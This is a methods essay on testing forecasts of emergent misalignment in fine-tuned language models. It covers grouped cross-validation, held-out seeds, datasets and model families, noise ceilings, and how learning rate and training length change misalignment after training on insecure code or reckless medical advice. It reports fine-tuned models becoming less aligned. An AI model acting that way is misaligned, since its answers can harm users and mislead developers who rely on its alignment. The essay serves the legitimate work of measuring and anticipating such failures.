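Grouped folds keep related prompts together. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used them in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* when testing whether a probe can locate a disturbance inside a model. As the model reads nine numbered sentences, the researchers add a vector to its activations at one of them, and the probe predicts which one. Each of 40 passages supplies nine trials, one for each position, for 360 in total. Five-fold cross-validation holds out eight whole passages at a time, so the probe trains on 288 trials and is never tested on a passage it trained on.

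Random folds might not have raised the score in this experiment. The nine trials of a passage share a text and an added vector but have nine different correct answers, so a probe that memorised the passage would tend to predict the wrong position for its held-out trials. Keeping all nine trials in the same fold removes this dependence, whether it would raise or lower the score.

Grouping by passage still allows individual sentences to recur. The passages draw on only 100 sentences, each appearing in 3.6 passages on average, and Rubin and colleagues point out that these scores do not test unseen sentences. In a separate experiment, they drew the training and test sentences from different pools. In untrained networks with random weights, probes located the strongest disturbances 31.5 per cent of the time, against 11.1 per cent for guessing. Similar probes, applied unchanged to new numbered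 text, were right 20.6 to 28.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the sentence numbers from that text, accuracy fell to between 11.1 and 12.2 per cent. Removing the numbers also shortened the text, so the numbering may not explain the whole drop.

For forecasts of alignment scores, the right way to group questions into folds depends on how the forecasts will be used. Each of the original emergent misalignment questions comes in three formats, so testing forecasts on new questions requires keeping all three versions in the same fold. To test forecasts on a new format, a researcher should hold out every question in that format, such as all the JSON versions. Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates from the 1,414 general questions, but some are probably still rewordings of others, so a researcher could cluster them by text embedding and assign whole clusters to folds.

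The inner folds of nested cross-validation need the same grouping, or the search will favour settings that are good at recognising paraphrases. The permutation test also has to keep the groups intact, because shuffling scores one by one destroys the similarity between paraphrases and can make the p-value too low. If the groups are of equal size, the analyst can move each group's scores together.

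### One training run

The scores for all 1,414 questions come from one fine-tuned model, however carefully a researcher groups the questions. They share the same dataset, learning rate and random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. More questions make the estimate for that model more precise but provide no evidence about other models. Testing whether the predictions transfer to another model requires holding out whole training runs.

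| Held out | Read-out fitted to | What a good score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Other questions in the same run | It can fill in missing scores for that run |
| Seed | A run with the same data and settings | The pattern does not depend on chance events in one run |
| Dataset | Runs on other datasets | It can help screen new data |
| Model family | Runs from other families | The relationship is not specific to one family |

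The last three tests should also use new questions. If the same questions appear in the old and new runs, a read-out can succeed by memorising which ones tend to get bad answers. The baseline for repeated questions is each question's average score over earlier runs, which requires no activations.

Datasets can also be near-copies of each other. For example, a read-out fitted to runs on bad medical advice might be tested on bad car-maintenance advice, which covers a different subject in the same style and with the same kind of harm. A harder test would hold out all the bad-advice datasets together and predict the effect of training on insecure code.

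Holding out a model family takes more preparation. A read-out fitted to Qwen activations cannot be applied directly to Llama's, because the two families' activations can differ in their number of coordinates, and those coordinates have no shared meaning. The read-out needs features that can be compared across families, such as the overlap between a question's activation and those of the training prompts.

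Schreiber and Goldstein show how much the seed can matter. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. Each trained model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a judge rated the completions from 0 to 10. For five of the models, the table shows how much lower the insecure-code version scored than the secure-code version. The other seven had no significant gap with either seed.

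| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

For Llama, changing the seed doubled the gap, but a forecast from the starting model's activations would have been the same for both seeds. Seed 200 gave the larger gap in all five models. This may be chance, because even if the two seeds were equivalent, the same seed would give the larger gap in all five models one time in 16. But the seed may also have fixed something the models shared, such as the order of the data. A study that trained every model with one seed could not detect such an effect.

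The significance labels make some of these differences look larger than they are. A gap of 0.99 was not significant for Llama, while a gap of 1.00 was significant for Qwen3-30B-Base. Forecasting the size of the gap avoids treating two nearly equal results as opposites.

Forecasts across starting models also need a baseline, and parameter count is a strong one that activations would have to improve on. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o, whose size was estimated, Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and the gap, which means size explains 45 per cent of the variance. For 12 models trained on reckless medical advice, the correlation was 0.90, and size explains 81 per cent of the variance.

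### The noise ceiling

Sampling noise limits the R² of even a perfect forecast, and the limit depends on the number of answers per question. If true averages have a variance of V across questions, and ratings of a single question's answers have an average variance of σ², the highest possible R² with *n* answers per question is

V/(V + σ²/n).

The scores that Zhang and colleagues publish for a Coder model trained on insecure code provide realistic numbers. Across the 24 questions, the average scores have a variance of about 61, and the ratings within a question have an average variance of about 307. Assuming 100 answers per question, sampling contributes about 3 of the 61, which leaves 58 for V. The ceiling then depends on *n* as follows:

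| Answers per question | Highest possible R² |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.36 |

An R² of 0.30 would be poor with 100 answers per question, but close to the highest achievable with three. Three completions per sentence were enough for Schreiber and Goldstein because they average 720 completions to score a model, but the same data would be a weak test of forecasts for individual prompts.

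Variation between training seeds also limits how accurate a forecast can be. Suppose the scores have a total variance of 625, of which 400 recurs whenever someone repeats the training, 175 is specific to one run, and 50 is sampling noise. A read-out fitted and tested on the same run could explain up to (400 + 175)/625, or 0.92, of the variance, because it can pick up some of what is specific to that run from the other questions. A forecast for a new run could explain at most 400/625, or 0.64. Under these assumptions, the question scores of two runs also have a correlation of 0.64, so one repeated run is enough to estimate the limit.

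Judges add another source of error. Schreiber and Goldstein had their main judge rate 100 completions twice, and 94 per cent of the scores were identical. When a second model rated the same completions, the rank correlation between the two judges was only 0.60. If only one judge's ratings were repeated, there would therefore appear to be almost no measurement error, yet a read-out fitted to that judge's scores might predict another judge's scores much less accurately.

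### Learning rate and training time

The starting model's activations are the same whether a developer trains for ten steps or a thousand. If the outcome depends on training settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps, activations alone cannot predict it.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with different learning-rate schedules and, for each set of questions, correlated the models' losses on the training data with their average scores. A positive correlation means that models that fitted the data more closely tended to be less aligned.

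| Questions | Alignment score | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| 320 harmfulness questions | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 200 general questions | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 24 original questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Using the logarithm of the loss raised the highest correlation to 0.86. On the 320 harmfulness questions, a run with a lower loss than another scored at most 1.5 points higher on alignment and 2.1 points higher on harmlessness. The schedule therefore seemed to matter mainly because it affected how closely the model fitted the data. However, part of the correlation may reflect a difference between two groups of runs, because the published training curves use two learning rates and runs with the same rate tend to end with similar losses.

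Schreiber and Goldstein tracked misalignment during training by testing saved checkpoints. For each run that became misaligned after training on insecure code, they found the last checkpoint at which the model was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart, and measured how much of the coding task it had learned by then.

| Model | Last safe step of 40, seed 100 | Task learned by then | Last safe step of 40, seed 200 | Task learned by then |
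|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 | 93.3% | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 | 96.6% | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No significant gap | – | 28 | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | No significant gap | – | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | No significant gap | – | 32 | 100% |

On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the task before misalignment became statistically significant. Smaller changes may have begun earlier.

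This fits the results on training loss if scores fall in proportion to the drop in the logarithm of the loss. A fall in loss from 0.2 to 0.1 then lowers scores as much as a fall from 1.6 to 0.8. A model could therefore develop much of its misalignment after it has almost mastered the task.

For DeepSeek-V3.1 with seed 100, the gap was close to zero at step 8 and 3.06 points at the end of training. A forecast based only on the starting model and the data would be the same at both points, so even the best compromise, 1.53, would be off by about 1.53 points each time. The learning rate can also change the gap. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3 per cent of the default rate, which reduced its gap from 2.38 to 0.56 points while keeping 97.7 per cent of its task performance.

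If a developer wants a forecast before choosing the training recipe, the forecast should be a range or a curve, such as the expected score at several values of the final loss. Fitting such a curve requires finished runs with different recipes. For screening data, the cautious choice is to forecast the score for the longest training and highest learning rate under consideration. The recipe may affect the ranking of questions less than it affects the average score, but the published results are averaged over schedules, so they can't be used to check this.

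A correction for training time would have to vary by dataset. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after an average of 38.6 per cent of task progress, and stopping early never avoided it without losing more than 10 per cent of task performance. A forecast for 20 steps of training might need a large downward adjustment for insecure code and almost none for medical advice.
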